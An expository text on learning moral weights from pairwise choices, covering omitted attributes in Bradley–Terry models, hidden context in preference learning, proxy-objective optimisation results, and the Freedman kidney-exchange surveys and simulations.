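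Suppose 70% of young patients and 20% of old patients have dependents. A random pair of one young and one old patient falls into one of four cases.

| Who has dependents | Share of pairs | Utility of young minus old | Chance that the young patient wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 1 | 0.7311 |
| Only the young patient | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 3 | 0.9526 |
| Only the old patient | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | −1 | 0.2689 |
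| Neither | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 1 | 0.7311 |

Multiplying each chance by its share of pairs and adding up gives

$$0.14(0.7311) + 0.56(0.9526) + 0.06(0.2689) + 0.24(0.7311) \approx 0.8274$$

so young patients win about 82.7% of these pairs. The researcher's model has a single weight *w*, and it fits this share exactly when $\sigma(w) = 0.8274$, which means $w = \ln(0.8274/0.1726) \approx 1.57$. But youth is worth only 1. The rest of the estimate comes from the dependents, whom young patients have more often.

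Anyone with some training in statistics will expect this, because age and dependents go together. It is less obvious that the estimate is still wrong when they don't. If half of each age group has dependents, young patients win

$$0.5(0.7311) + 0.25(0.9526) + 0.25(0.2689) \approx 0.6709$$

of the pairs, and the fitted weight is $\ln(0.6709/0.3291) \approx 0.71$, which is too low.

In ordinary linear regression, leaving out a variable that is uncorrelated with the others does not bias their coefficients. Logistic choice differs because the curve $\sigma$ flattens towards its ends. When both patients have dependents or neither does, the young patient is chosen 73% of the time. If only the young patient has dependents, this rises to 95%, but if only the old patient does, it falls to 27%, which is a much bigger change. The young patient's average rate therefore moves towards 50%, and the estimated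 weight on age shrinks.

This shrinkage does little damage by itself, because it reduces all the weights by about the same proportion. With dependents split half and half, a recorded attribute with a true weight of 2 would get a fitted weight of about 1.46 from pairs that differ only in that attribute, and it would still count for about twice as much as youth.

The decisions depend more on which patient has dependents. A rule that considers only age and gives youth a positive weight always picks the young patient. That choice has the lower true utility whenever the old patient has dependents and the young one has none.

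| Young and old patients with dependents | Pairs won by the young patient | Fitted age weight | Pairs in which the old patient has higher utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 20% | 82.7% | 1.57 | 6% |
| 50% and 50% | 67.1% | 0.71 | 25% |
| 20% and 70% | 48.6% | −0.06 | 56% |

A hospital that fits the rule in the first population and then uses it in the last one will go against the respondents' values in 56% of pairs. Refitting the rule on new answers would help only a little. The weight would be −0.06, so the rule would always pick the old patient and would be wrong in the other 44% of pairs.

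In the first population, though, picking the young patient is the best rule for someone who knows only the patients' ages, because young patients have a higher utility by $1 + 2(0.7 - 0.2) = 2$ points on average. But it would be a mistake to read 1.57 as the moral importance of youth, because it mixes the respondents' values with a fact about who has dependents in that population, and the recorded answers do not show how much comes from each.

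### What respondents fill in

The example fits data on real decisions, where the people deciding often know more than was recorded. Survey respondents usually know only what is in the description, as in the kidney survey that left out dependents, though they can still guess at what is missing.

Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey studied such guesses in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018). An experimenter who varies one attribute of an imaginary scenario usually wants to know the effect of that attribute alone. This requires information equivalence, meaning that respondents who read different versions hold the same beliefs about everything else in the scenario. The assumption often fails. Calling a country a democracy, for example, also changes where respondents think it is, so the measured effect of the label includes the effect of the supposed location.

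The same thing can happen with age. Suppose a respondent in the constructed example sees only the patients' ages, believes that 70% of young and 20% of old patients have dependents, and judges each patient by the average for their age group. She prefers the young patient by 2 points, so the fitted weight is 2. This is higher than 1.57 because she imagines the same average patients each time, and the dependents no longer add noise. If her beliefs are mistaken, the weight on youth will include the mistake.

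Researchers can check for this with what Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey call placebo tests, which ask respondents about features that the manipulated attribute should not affect. A kidney survey could ask how likely each patient is to have small children. Preventing the problem is harder. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey found that merely encouraging respondents to think of the scenario abstractly did not work. Specifying background details evened out beliefs about those details and others closely correlated with them, but not about the rest. Their most promising method was to build a natural experiment into the story, so that the attribute arises by chance. This suits some medical attributes better than others. A lottery could plausibly determine which of two volunteers donated an organ years ago, but not a patient's age.

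People who judge trolley cases often object that they know nothing about the people on the tracks (Szabo and Modgil, 2025, *Accounting for Context*). The five could be escaped murderers, and the one could be a scientist close to a medical breakthrough. Respondents who don't object presumably make the reasonable guess that everyone on the tracks is an ordinary person.

### What choices cannot separate

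In the example with dependents split half and half, the missing attribute ended up as noise. Choices determine the weights only relative to the amount of noise, so a fitted weight of 0.71 on youth could equally belong to someone who gives youth 1 point but answers less predictably, either because she is careless or because she responds to something the researcher left out.

This matters when researchers compare or combine people. If two groups have the same values but one answers less consistently, that group's weights will all be smaller, and a careless reader could conclude that its members care less about everything. When researchers average individual respondents' weights, a respondent who answers with half as much noise gets weights twice as large, and so has twice the influence on the average.

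Separating people's values from their errors is harder. With a noise parameter $\beta$, the probability of choosing *i* over *j* is $\sigma(\beta(u_i - u_j))$, which stays the same if both $\beta$ and the utilities change sign. A respondent who picks the young may value youth and choose sensibly, value old age and systematically choose the opposite of what she values, or have no preference and choose out of habit.

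In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this. Any behaviour is compatible with any set of preferences if nothing is assumed about how the person turns preferences into behaviour. They also showed that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because absurd explanations like the last two are about as simple as the sensible one. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, cite the result as one reason it is so hard to specify what people want from an AI system.

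A defender of estimated utility functions can reject the freedom that the proof relies on by assuming that people mostly choose what they think is better. This assumption is reasonable, and it rules out respondents choosing the opposite of what they value, but it leaves more plausible ambiguities unresolved. Suppose respondents choose young patients more often than a researcher thinks youth alone can justify. The excess may come from a prejudice against old people, which respondents would like a machine to avoid, or from a concern for children that the descriptions omit. If the researcher mistakes that concern for a prejudice and corrects it, the correction will remove something that respondents value. Asking respondents for their reasons would help, but only if they know their reasons and report them honestly.

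### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of what happens when answers depend on something the model leaves out, which they call hidden context. Hidden context includes facts that only the respondent can see, the respondent's identity when a researcher pools many people's answers, and the instructions they followed when a researcher mixes data from different tasks. The paper focuses mainly on chatbots, which companies train on people's comparisons of possible replies.

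Their model gives each option *a* a utility $u(a,z)$ that depends on the hidden context *z*. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons that *a* wins against *b* across all contexts. The Borda count of *a*, after an old voting rule, is its average share of wins against the set $\mathcal{A}$ of available options:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fits a higher utility to option *a* than to option *b* exactly when *a* has the higher Borda count. They assume unlimited data in which every pair of options appears equally often, and that each option's utility can take any value, unconstrained by an additive formula.

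At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, as with the totals of 135, 95 and 70 wins for the three imaginary patients at the start. Predicted wins rise with fitted utility, so options with more wins must have higher fitted utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large utilities to ensure that a best fit exists. This adds a term to the predicted wins that also rises with utility, so the order doesn't change.

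The order by wins can differ from the order by average utility. In the last population of the constructed example, where 20% of young and 70% of old patients have dependents, the two groups have the same average utility, because $1 + 2(0.2 - 0.7) = 0$. Yet the old patients win 51.4% of the pairs, so the model ranks them higher. If youth were worth 1.05 points instead of 1, young patients would have the higher average, but old patients would still win 50.5% of the pairs. This happens because the old patients usually lead by a small margin, while the young patients sometimes lead by a large one, which adds little to their wins because $\sigma$ flattens out.

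Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an imaginary chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for students with low incomes. If 80% of users prefer other content, information about the grants wins 20% of comparisons, whether the remaining users find it mildly useful or can't afford college without it. Training on these comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. The same theorem implies that people have a reason to exaggerate, since voters under the Borda count can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

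A defender could reject the assumption that every pair appears equally often, but if some pairs appear more often than others, the fitted order may also depend on the schedule of questions. A defender could more plausibly deny that average utility is the right standard. When the hidden context is the respondent's identity, averaging requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which choices don't reveal. The Borda count at least treats respondents equally. This defence doesn't work when the hidden context is a fact about the patients. In the constructed example, all the respondents have the same utility function, and by that function a lead of 3 points is worth three times as much as a lead of 1.

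Researchers can also ask people for ratings instead of choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical ratings by least squares recovers the average utility, provided people give meaningful numbers. They also propose estimating a spread of possible scores for each option, since a wide spread is a sign that something is missing. A 2026 paper by Ge and colleagues, which Flanigan and Si cite, reports that when researchers have few comparisons, they can't identify the facts about a population that they would need for an objective that takes inequality into account.

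### Priorities that leave no trace

Recording more attributes would solve the problem of dependents, but not the problem of inseparable priorities such as proportional treatment. To prove that questions about single cases can erase such priorities, Flanigan and Si model how a respondent might answer such a question. She considers every rule the machine could follow in all the other cases and, for each rule, works out how much better her priority fares if the machine chooses *y* rather than *y′* in the case at hand. She then combines these differences into one verdict. Flanigan and Si assume that the verdict depends on the sizes of the differences, not on which rule each comes from, and that if all the differences are equal, the verdict equals that common value.

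Their smallest example has two goods and two recipients, *a* and *b*. An egalitarian priority scores 1 if each recipient gets a good and 0 if one gets both. The decision is who should get the first good. Giving it to *a* rather than *b* raises the score by 1 if the second good goes to *b*, and lowers it by 1 if the second goes to *a*. Over the four possible rules, the gaps in favour of *a* are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1. The gaps in favour of *b* are the same numbers in a different order. Any method of combining them that ignores the order gives *a* and *b* equal support, so equality has no effect on the decision.

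The respondent then answers according to her other priorities. Suppose *a* is a relative, and she puts 90% of her weight on equality and 10% on family. She will lean slightly towards *a* in both questions. Because choices don't separate the scale of utility from noise, her slight lean looks just like the answers of a noisier respondent who cares only about family. A Bradley–Terry model fits her answers perfectly and would give both goods to *a*. By her own priorities, that allocation scores 0.1, whereas giving one good to each recipient scores $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$.

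Collecting more answers of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. Flanigan and Si prove that the weight on equality could lie anywhere from zero to just below one without changing the respondent's answers. Even a researcher who knows that people may give priority to equality, and looks for it, can't determine the weight from those answers.

The priority disappears completely only if the gaps balance exactly. Otherwise it leaves a signal that the researcher can misread. Flanigan and Si show this with a respondent who wants *a* to get slightly more than half of the goods. Let the target shares be 55% and 45%, and let a rule's score be minus the sum of the squared deviations from them. With two goods, giving one to each recipient scores −0.005, giving both to *a* scores −0.405, and giving both to *b* scores −0.605. If the other good goes to *b*, choosing *a* improves the score by 0.6. If it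 goes to *a*, choosing *a* worsens the score by 0.4. A respondent who averages the two will favour *a* for the first good and, by the same reasoning, for the second. The resulting model gives everything to *a*, although the respondent wanted a nearly even split.

The assumption most open to challenge is that she treats all the other rules alike. Real respondents have expectations, and someone who thinks that machines usually shortchange *b* will lean towards *b*, so her concern for equality will show in her answers. A survey could even supply the expectation by saying who received the last few goods, but each answer would then depend on that history, and the researcher's model would have to include it.

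Some priorities of this kind produce circular choices that no Bradley–Terry model can fit, so a persistent misfit may be a sign of them. Flanigan and Si recommend asking people directly what they want from the rule as a whole, then using their answers to interpret their choices.

### Optimising an incomplete objective

The errors so far are errors of estimation, and they become more serious when a machine searches many possible outcomes for the one with the highest score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about *L* attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but a resource constraint stops all of them from rising at once. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

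Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement because they are the easiest to measure. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total utility of 16. As it shifts resources to revenue and engagement, utility can at first rise, reaching 20 when all four quantities equal 5. If the lowest possible value is 0, the system ends up with about 7.07 units each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being. Utility has then fallen to about 14.1, while the objective has risen from 2 to about 14.1.

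Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every unmentioned attribute must end up at its minimum, which here is zero. If one were above its minimum, the machine could take a little more from it and use the freed resources to raise its score.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Suppose that for every level of utility, however low, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a compact set. This roughly means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. Then optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level, as long as at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, the loss stays limited for some incomplete objective and some path of optimisation.

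The proof extends the idea of shifting resources. Because the set of acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest score on the machine's objective. From that state, the machine can slightly reduce an attribute the objective omits and raise one it includes. The new state scores higher than any acceptable state, so a machine that keeps pushing its score towards the maximum must leave the acceptable set.

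A kidney exchange violates several of these assumptions. It chooses from a finite list of swaps, so it can't reduce any variable indefinitely. Even if its utility function leaves out dependents, it can't make patients younger at the expense of their dependents, because it can't change the patients. At worst it would pass over every patient with dependents, which would be bad, but the harm would be limited. The theorem is more relevant to systems that can reshape their surroundings over a long time. Even for a kidney exchange, though, it gives some support to using estimated scores only to break ties, since that limits how strongly the program can optimize for them.

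Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also discuss two remedies. First, if the machine can hold the unmentioned attributes at their starting values, every gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. Second, the person can regularly update the objective to mention the attributes whose improvement currently matters most per unit of resources, provided that the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly. Under additional assumptions about the shape of the utility function and the constraint, combining both methods leads to the best possible outcome. But the updates require somebody who knows all the attributes and can see when one is deteriorating, so they help much less with an attribute nobody has thought of than with one that is too hard to write into the objective.

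An objective can also fail in ways other than omission. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a stand-in for utility does harm. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth finds the earlier work insightful but says it considers too few kinds of stand-in. An objective might be sensitive to every attribute and still be simpler than a person's real values.

Cross and colleagues consider objectives that rise with all the right attributes but may trade them off at the wrong rates. For instance, a restaurant's AI system has an objective that rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but make them worse. The Pareto frontier consists of the outcomes where no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the attributes are bounded, some objective of this kind leads to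 an outcome that people value at $\eta$ or less if and only if the frontier contains such an outcome. This is because, for any point on the frontier, one can construct an increasing objective that peaks only there. One such objective makes the restaurant serve as many meals as possible, regardless of satisfaction.

The constructed example shows how a missing attribute can lead to wrong trade-offs among the recorded ones. In the first population, where 70% of young and 20% of old patients have dependents, suppose urgency is also recorded, is worth 1.3 points, and is unrelated to having dependents. The fitted weight of urgency, estimated from pairs of patients of the same age, is about 1.0, while that of youth is 1.57. A rule with these weights ranks a non-urgent young patient above an urgent old one. This ranking is reasonable as long as young patients are more likely to have dependents, but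 it is wrong once both age groups are equally likely to have them, because urgency is worth more than youth.

A system can match people's judgments in most cases and still choose the outcome they value least. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where an AI system controls two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains collide. A system that assigns the same values as people to the first three settings but values the collision at 1 will choose the collision, even though it would get three of the four settings right on a test.

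These proofs show that bad objectives exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show how likely training is to produce one. Someone who fits a moral utility function can reply that estimation errors tend to be modest and aren't directed towards the worst point on the frontier. That seems right for most cases, but it depends on the missing attributes behaving as they did in the data. Cross and colleagues suggest using systems that don't maximise, such as quantilizers, which choose from among the better options rather than always taking the best one.

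### Adjusting the weights to the context

If a survey leaves out the circumstances of a decision, the machine could adjust for them when it acts. Szabo and Modgil examine this for machines that combine several ethical theories. Each theory scores every action and has a weight that reflects how many people support it. They think the weights should depend on the context because the surveys that measure them use simplified dilemmas. For instance, a theory that relies on predicting consequences should count for less when the machine has little time or computing power to predict them.

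Adjustments of this kind can provably violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to place one action above another if every theory does. One example is a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either a supply of insulin, which many patients may need, or one unconscious patient in another room. The robot uses two theories. Under act utilitarianism, it estimates the consequences of each action. Under two-level utilitarianism, it follows established rules where they exist and estimates consequences only where they don't. There is a rule about saving people in danger but none about insulin.

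The initial weights are 0.6 for act utilitarianism and 0.4 for the two-level theory. Because the robot's predictions are unreliable, it multiplies a theory's weight by 0.1 wherever the theory depends on them, then rescales the weights for each action so that they add up to 1. Both theories depend on predictions about the insulin, so rescaling restores their weights to 0.6 and 0.4 for that action. For the patient, only act utilitarianism loses weight, falling to 0.06, and rescaling then gives it about 0.13 and the two-level theory about 0.87.

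| Theory | Score for insulin | Weight for insulin | Score for patient | Weight for patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories favour saving the insulin, but the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. The University of California, Berkeley once admitted a larger share of men than of women overall, although its departments admitted women at higher rates. This happened because women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Szabo and Modgil think the reversal shows the limits of methods that ignore context, and they don't regard it as a defect.

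The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because admission rates have a natural zero and moral scores may not. If the act utilitarian scores were 4 for the insulin and 3 for the patient, instead of 1 and 0, they would represent the same preference with the same strength. But the totals would then be 4 for the insulin and 3 for the patient, and the robot would save the insulin. Adding a constant to one theory's scores can change the result only if the weights differ between the actions, and pairwise choices determine utilities only up to such a constant.

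A defender of the weak Pareto principle can therefore reject separate weights for separate actions and still take context into account, because the robot could lower a theory's score for an action when the predicted benefits are doubtful. If the doubts about the blockade are serious enough, two-level utilitarianism will give saving the patient the higher score. The theories will then disagree, and the robot can choose to save the patient without overruling both.

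## Choice experiments on who should get a kidney

Freedman and colleagues carried out the whole method once, from asking people what ought to matter to running an exchange program with the resulting weights. Their study is unusually easy to check because Freedman's thesis on the same surveys, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (2017), includes the full questionnaires and the votes for each patient in every comparison.

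### From eight attributes to three

One hundred workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, read about a country that keeps a waiting list for kidneys from strangers. They listed factors that the country's policy morally should and should not consider. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. They discarded factors that the US matching program already considers, such as medical compatibility, and kept the categories that more people endorsed than rejected.

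| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health, apart from the kidney disease | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected length and quality of life after surgery | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude, including mental readiness for surgery | 6 | 0 |

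Freedman and colleagues kept only the top three categories, cutting the list where mentions dropped sharply from 44 to 18. This left out five considerations that more people endorsed than rejected. They chose the cutoff by how many people mentioned a consideration, not by how many of those people approved of it. Expected life after surgery had the same eight-to-one ratio of approval to disapproval as age, and nobody objected to attitude.

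An open question like this one favours whatever comes to mind first. Freedman and colleagues concede that perhaps 30 people would have said yes if asked directly about criminal records, but few thought of them while reading about health policy. The instructions also used age as their example, which probably inflated the number of people who mentioned it. The researchers hoped this effect was small, because age had been a common answer in informal trials. Asking every respondent about every category would have given more comparable numbers.

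The descriptions then narrowed each category to a single contrast. Patients were 30 or 70 years old. For health behaviour, they had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and for general health, they had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problems. Freedman explains in her thesis that she chose 30 rather than 20 so that the young heavy drinkers would not also be breaking the law. A weight estimated for health behaviour therefore applies to heavy drinking, and Freedman and colleagues say it may not carry over to other unhealthy habits, such as drinking soda.

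### How 289 people chose

Another 289 workers imagined having to give an available kidney to one of two patients. Both patients had joined the waiting list at the same time, came from the same neighbourhood and were compatible with the kidney. Each respondent judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients in random order and could not call a tie, which produced 8,092 answers. Half the respondents saw each pair in the opposite order on the screen, but this hardly mattered, since the scores fitted to the two halves never differ by more than 0.016.

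Freedman and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry model in two ways. The first gives each patient profile its own score. In the second, additive version, the logarithm of a profile's score is the sum of separate weights for age, drinking and cancer, plus a random error term for that profile.

| Patient | Comparisons won | Free score | Additive score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
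| Young, light drinker, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| Young, heavy drinker, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| Old, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| Young, heavy drinker, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| Old, light drinker, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| Old, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.7% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Old, heavy drinker, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Both the preprint and the journal version of the paper appear to print the additive scores beside the wrong patients, so the last column needs a correction. In an additive model, each drawback multiplies a patient's score by a fixed factor. The paper gives 0.291 for a young patient whose only drawback is heavy drinking and 0.132 for one whose only drawback is cancer. A young patient with both should score 0.291 × 0.132, or about 0.038, but the paper gives 0.089.

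The likely cause is that the rows of the printed table are in order of popularity, while the additive scores seem to be in order of the patients' ID numbers. Matching each score to its ID number swaps the scores of patients 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7, which makes all the products correct. The logarithmic weights are about −1.23 for cancer, −2.03 for heavy drinking and −2.42 for being 70. The corresponding free estimates, each taken from the patient with only that drawback, are −1.44, −2.27 and −2.66.

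Swapping only patients 4 and 5 would also make the scores additive, but cancer would then count for more than drinking, which the raw votes contradict. Light drinkers won 77.6% of the comparisons with heavy drinkers, and the weights above imply 77.8%. Exchanging the weights for drinking and cancer would lower the implied figure to 66%. The free and the corrected additive scores rank the eight patients identically, so a sum of three weights summarises the pooled answers well. The slip does not affect the later simulations, which used the free scores.

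### Where the scores and the votes disagree

The votes on individual pairs fit less well, even if every patient has a free score. Freedman's thesis makes the comparison possible.

| Comparison | Observed share | Share the free scores imply |
|---|---|---|
| Best patient over the same patient with heavy drinking | 96.2% | 90.6% |
| Best patient over the same patient aged 70 | 92.4% | 93.5% |
| Young heavy drinker over old light drinker, both healthy | 62.3% | 59.6% |
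| Young heavy drinker with cancer over old healthy light drinker | 52.2% | 33.8% |
| Best patient over worst patient | 95.2% | 99.7% |

Respondents chose the light drinker 95.6% of the time when two patients differed only in drinking, and the young patient 93.4% of the time when they differed only in age. Under a Bradley–Terry model, these shares imply that drinking counts for at least as much as age. But in the two comparisons between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same state of health, respondents chose the young patient 62.8% of the time. The gap between 95.6% and 93.4% may be due to chance, but even if the two shares were equal, the model would predict an even split between these two patients.

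One explanation is that people differ in which attributes they are willing to use. Someone who thinks age should never count, as ten people in the first survey did, must pick at random between patients who differ only in age. That lowers the agreement about age without showing how much it matters to everyone else. Perhaps nearly everyone will use drinking to choose between two otherwise identical patients, but many give it little weight when the patients also differ in other ways. The pooled votes can't confirm this explanation, but they show that agreement about an attribute is a poor measure of its importance.

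The old healthy light drinker scores higher than the young heavy drinker with cancer because the older patient won more comparisons overall. However, when respondents chose directly between the two, the younger patient won by 151 votes to 138. Although that margin could be due to chance, the model predicts only about 98 votes for the younger patient. A program that uses the scores would give the kidney to the older patient, against the majority vote.

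The majority answers to all 28 questions form a dictionary ordering, in which age decides first, then drinking, then cancer. The fitted weights do not reproduce this ordering because drinking and cancer together outweigh age. However, anyone who gives age absolute priority must choose the young heavy drinker with cancer over the old healthy light drinker, and 138 of the 289 respondents did not. The majority answers therefore do not show that most people give age absolute priority.

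### Putting the scores into an exchange

A kidney exchange must choose among combinations of swaps, so a ranking of patients is only part of what it needs. Its program represents each patient-donor pair as a point and draws an arrow from one pair to another if the first pair's donor can give to the second pair's patient. A closed loop of arrows, called a cycle, is a possible set of transplants. Surgeons must operate on everyone in a cycle at the same time, since a donor could otherwise back out once his own patient has a kidney. Exchanges therefore limit cycles to a few pairs. Many also allow chains, which start with a donor who gives a kidney without asking for one in return.

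Let $x_c$ be 1 if the program carries out cycle or chain *c* and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_c$ be the total weight of the transplants in *c*. The program solves

$$\max \sum_c w_c x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \text{ containing } v} x_c \le 1 \ \text{ for every pair } v$$

The constraint stops the program from using any pair twice. If cycles may contain three or more pairs, the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. This is why exchanges use specialised software.

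Freedman and colleagues solve the problem twice. At first every patient has a weight of 1, which gives the largest possible number of transplants, *Q*. The program then maximises the sum of the survey scores under an additional constraint,

$$\sum_c |c|\,x_c \ge Q$$

where $|c|$ is the number of pairs in *c*. One of their examples offers a choice between a cycle of three pairs and a cycle of two. The program always takes the larger cycle, even if it has to leave out a patient whom every respondent would favour.

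The rule is a moral choice, and Freedman doubts in her thesis that everyone would accept it. She writes that many people would rather save 99 otherwise healthy children than 100 elderly and sick adults, though she cites no evidence for this. She suggests asking people to compare groups of different sizes, which would let the program choose a smaller group over a larger one.

The rule stops the program from trading the number of patients treated against their profiles, a trade the survey did not cover, but the program still adds up scores when it compares groups of the same size. Suppose two solutions treat the same number of patients and differ in only two of them. One includes the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked of the eight patients, and the other includes two young light drinkers with cancer. The fitted scores add up to 1.003 for the first pair and 0.473 for the second, so the program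 chooses the first pair. The survey included no questions comparing pairs of patients either, and other scores with the same ranking could reverse the result.

### What changed in the simulations

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 five-year simulations for each program. Every day some pairs joined the pool, others left, and the program chose matches. Each match had a 50% chance of going ahead, because surgeons in real exchanges often reject an organ or discover an incompatibility at the last minute.

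The program matched about 61.7% of pairs with or without the survey scores. The scores could have changed this total, because treating one patient today affects which matches are possible later. Instead, they mainly changed which patients got a match. Every kind of patient had about a 62% chance without the scores, but the program matched the top patient profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one when it used them.

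Almost all of this difference was among pairs with unfavourable blood types. A patient with type O blood can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and a donor with type AB blood can give only to a type AB patient. Pairs with such a patient or donor are hard to match, so several usually compete for the same opening. Other pairs had plenty of openings, so they were matched at similarly high rates whatever their scores.

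The policy thus mainly disadvantages people such as a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood. Whether patients who are already hard to match should bear this burden is a moral question about the policy as a whole. The survey could not reveal respondents' views on it because both patients in every question were compatible with the kidney. Freedman and colleagues decline to say whether the result counts for or against using such priorities.

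They also tested whether the sizes of the scores matter by replacing the fitted scores with numbers that fall in equal steps from 1 to 0.993, in the same order. In the example with two patients in each group, these numbers reverse the decision, because 1 + 0.993 is less than 0.999 + 0.999. But over the whole simulation, using these or other numbers with the same ranking made very little difference. So even if the scale of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary, that seems to matter little, at least in an exchange that uses them only to break ties.

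Omitting an attribute can change the ranking itself. Under the additive weights, a healthy young heavy drinker leads a healthy old light drinker by 2.42 − 2.03 = 0.39. If only the older patient has dependents, the order should reverse once dependents are worth more than 0.39, which is about a third of the weight of skin cancer in remission.

### What age and drinking may stand for

The weight on drinking could reflect beliefs that heavy drinkers brought the disease on themselves, would damage the new kidney, or would die sooner of something else. Freedman and colleagues specified that the drinking was before the diagnosis, because patients who drink afterwards lose their place on the waiting list. This makes the worry about damage to the new kidney less reasonable, but a respondent could still expect a patient to start drinking again.

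More votes would not separate these concerns. Suppose that respondents care about age only because a 30-year-old would gain 20 more years of life than a 70-year-old. Each year of life then has a weight of 2.42/20, or about 0.12. If respondents believe that heavy drinking takes five years off a patient's life, the lost years account for about 0.6 of the 2.03 weight on drinking, leaving about 1.4 for blame. If they believe that it takes off 17 years, the lost years account for the whole weight, leaving none for blame. Both groups would give the same answers to all 28 questions.

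If doctors expect a former heavy drinker to recover normally, respondents who care only about years of life gained would drop the penalty for drinking, while respondents who blame the patient would keep it. Cancer raises the same difficulty, because many respondents probably had little idea how dangerous skin cancer in remission is. Freedman and colleagues recommend giving expert advice about prognosis to whoever makes such judgments in practice.

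It would help if researchers stated each patient's expected years of life separately from age and said whether drinking caused the kidney disease. If the preference for young patients disappeared when both patients were expected to gain ten years, that would be good evidence that respondents had used age as a stand-in for years of life gained. But adding these as two yes-or-no attributes would raise the number of patient profiles from eight to 32 and the number of pairs from 28 to 496, too many for any respondent to judge.

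Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. Freedman and colleagues asked respondents to explain their strategy at the end of the survey, but neither the thesis nor the later paper analyses the explanations. Keswani and colleagues later interviewed people about this kind of reasoning.

### Drawing weights from a distribution

A single set of scores also does not reflect disagreement among the respondents. When a patient from the top profile ties with a patient from any other, the original program always chooses the one from the top profile, even though some respondents would have chosen the other. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tried to give those respondents some influence.

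She used the same answers but assumed that each person has their own weights $\beta$ for age, drinking and cancer, which vary across the population according to a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The likelihood of respondent *k*'s answers is

$$L_k = \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim N(\mu,\Sigma)}\left[\prod_{\text{pairs}} \frac{e^{\beta \cdot x_{\text{chosen}}}}{e^{\beta \cdot x_{\text{chosen}}} + e^{\beta \cdot x_{\text{rejected}}}}\right]$$

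where *x* lists a patient's attributes. The product is inside the average, so the same weights must account for all 28 of a person's answers. This lets the model distinguish a population of consistent people who disagree with each other from a population of similar people who answer erratically. Pooled votes alone can look the same in both cases.

Whenever a new pair enters the exchange, the program draws one set of weights from the fitted distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive that pair's donor kidney. The draw does not depend on the donor's own opinions. The program still treats as many patients as possible. In 50 five-year simulations, it matched about 62% of pairs, as did a program with a single set of scores and one that treated all patients equally. The program with a single set of scores matched almost every patient with the top profile. The program with sampled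 weights also favoured popular profiles, but less strongly.

Freedman judges the programs by the rank of each recipient's profile, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst), according to the weights drawn for the donor's pair. The median average rank was 3.24 with sampled weights, 3.66 with a single set of scores and 4.06 with equal treatment. She concludes that sampling satisfies the population's preferences better.

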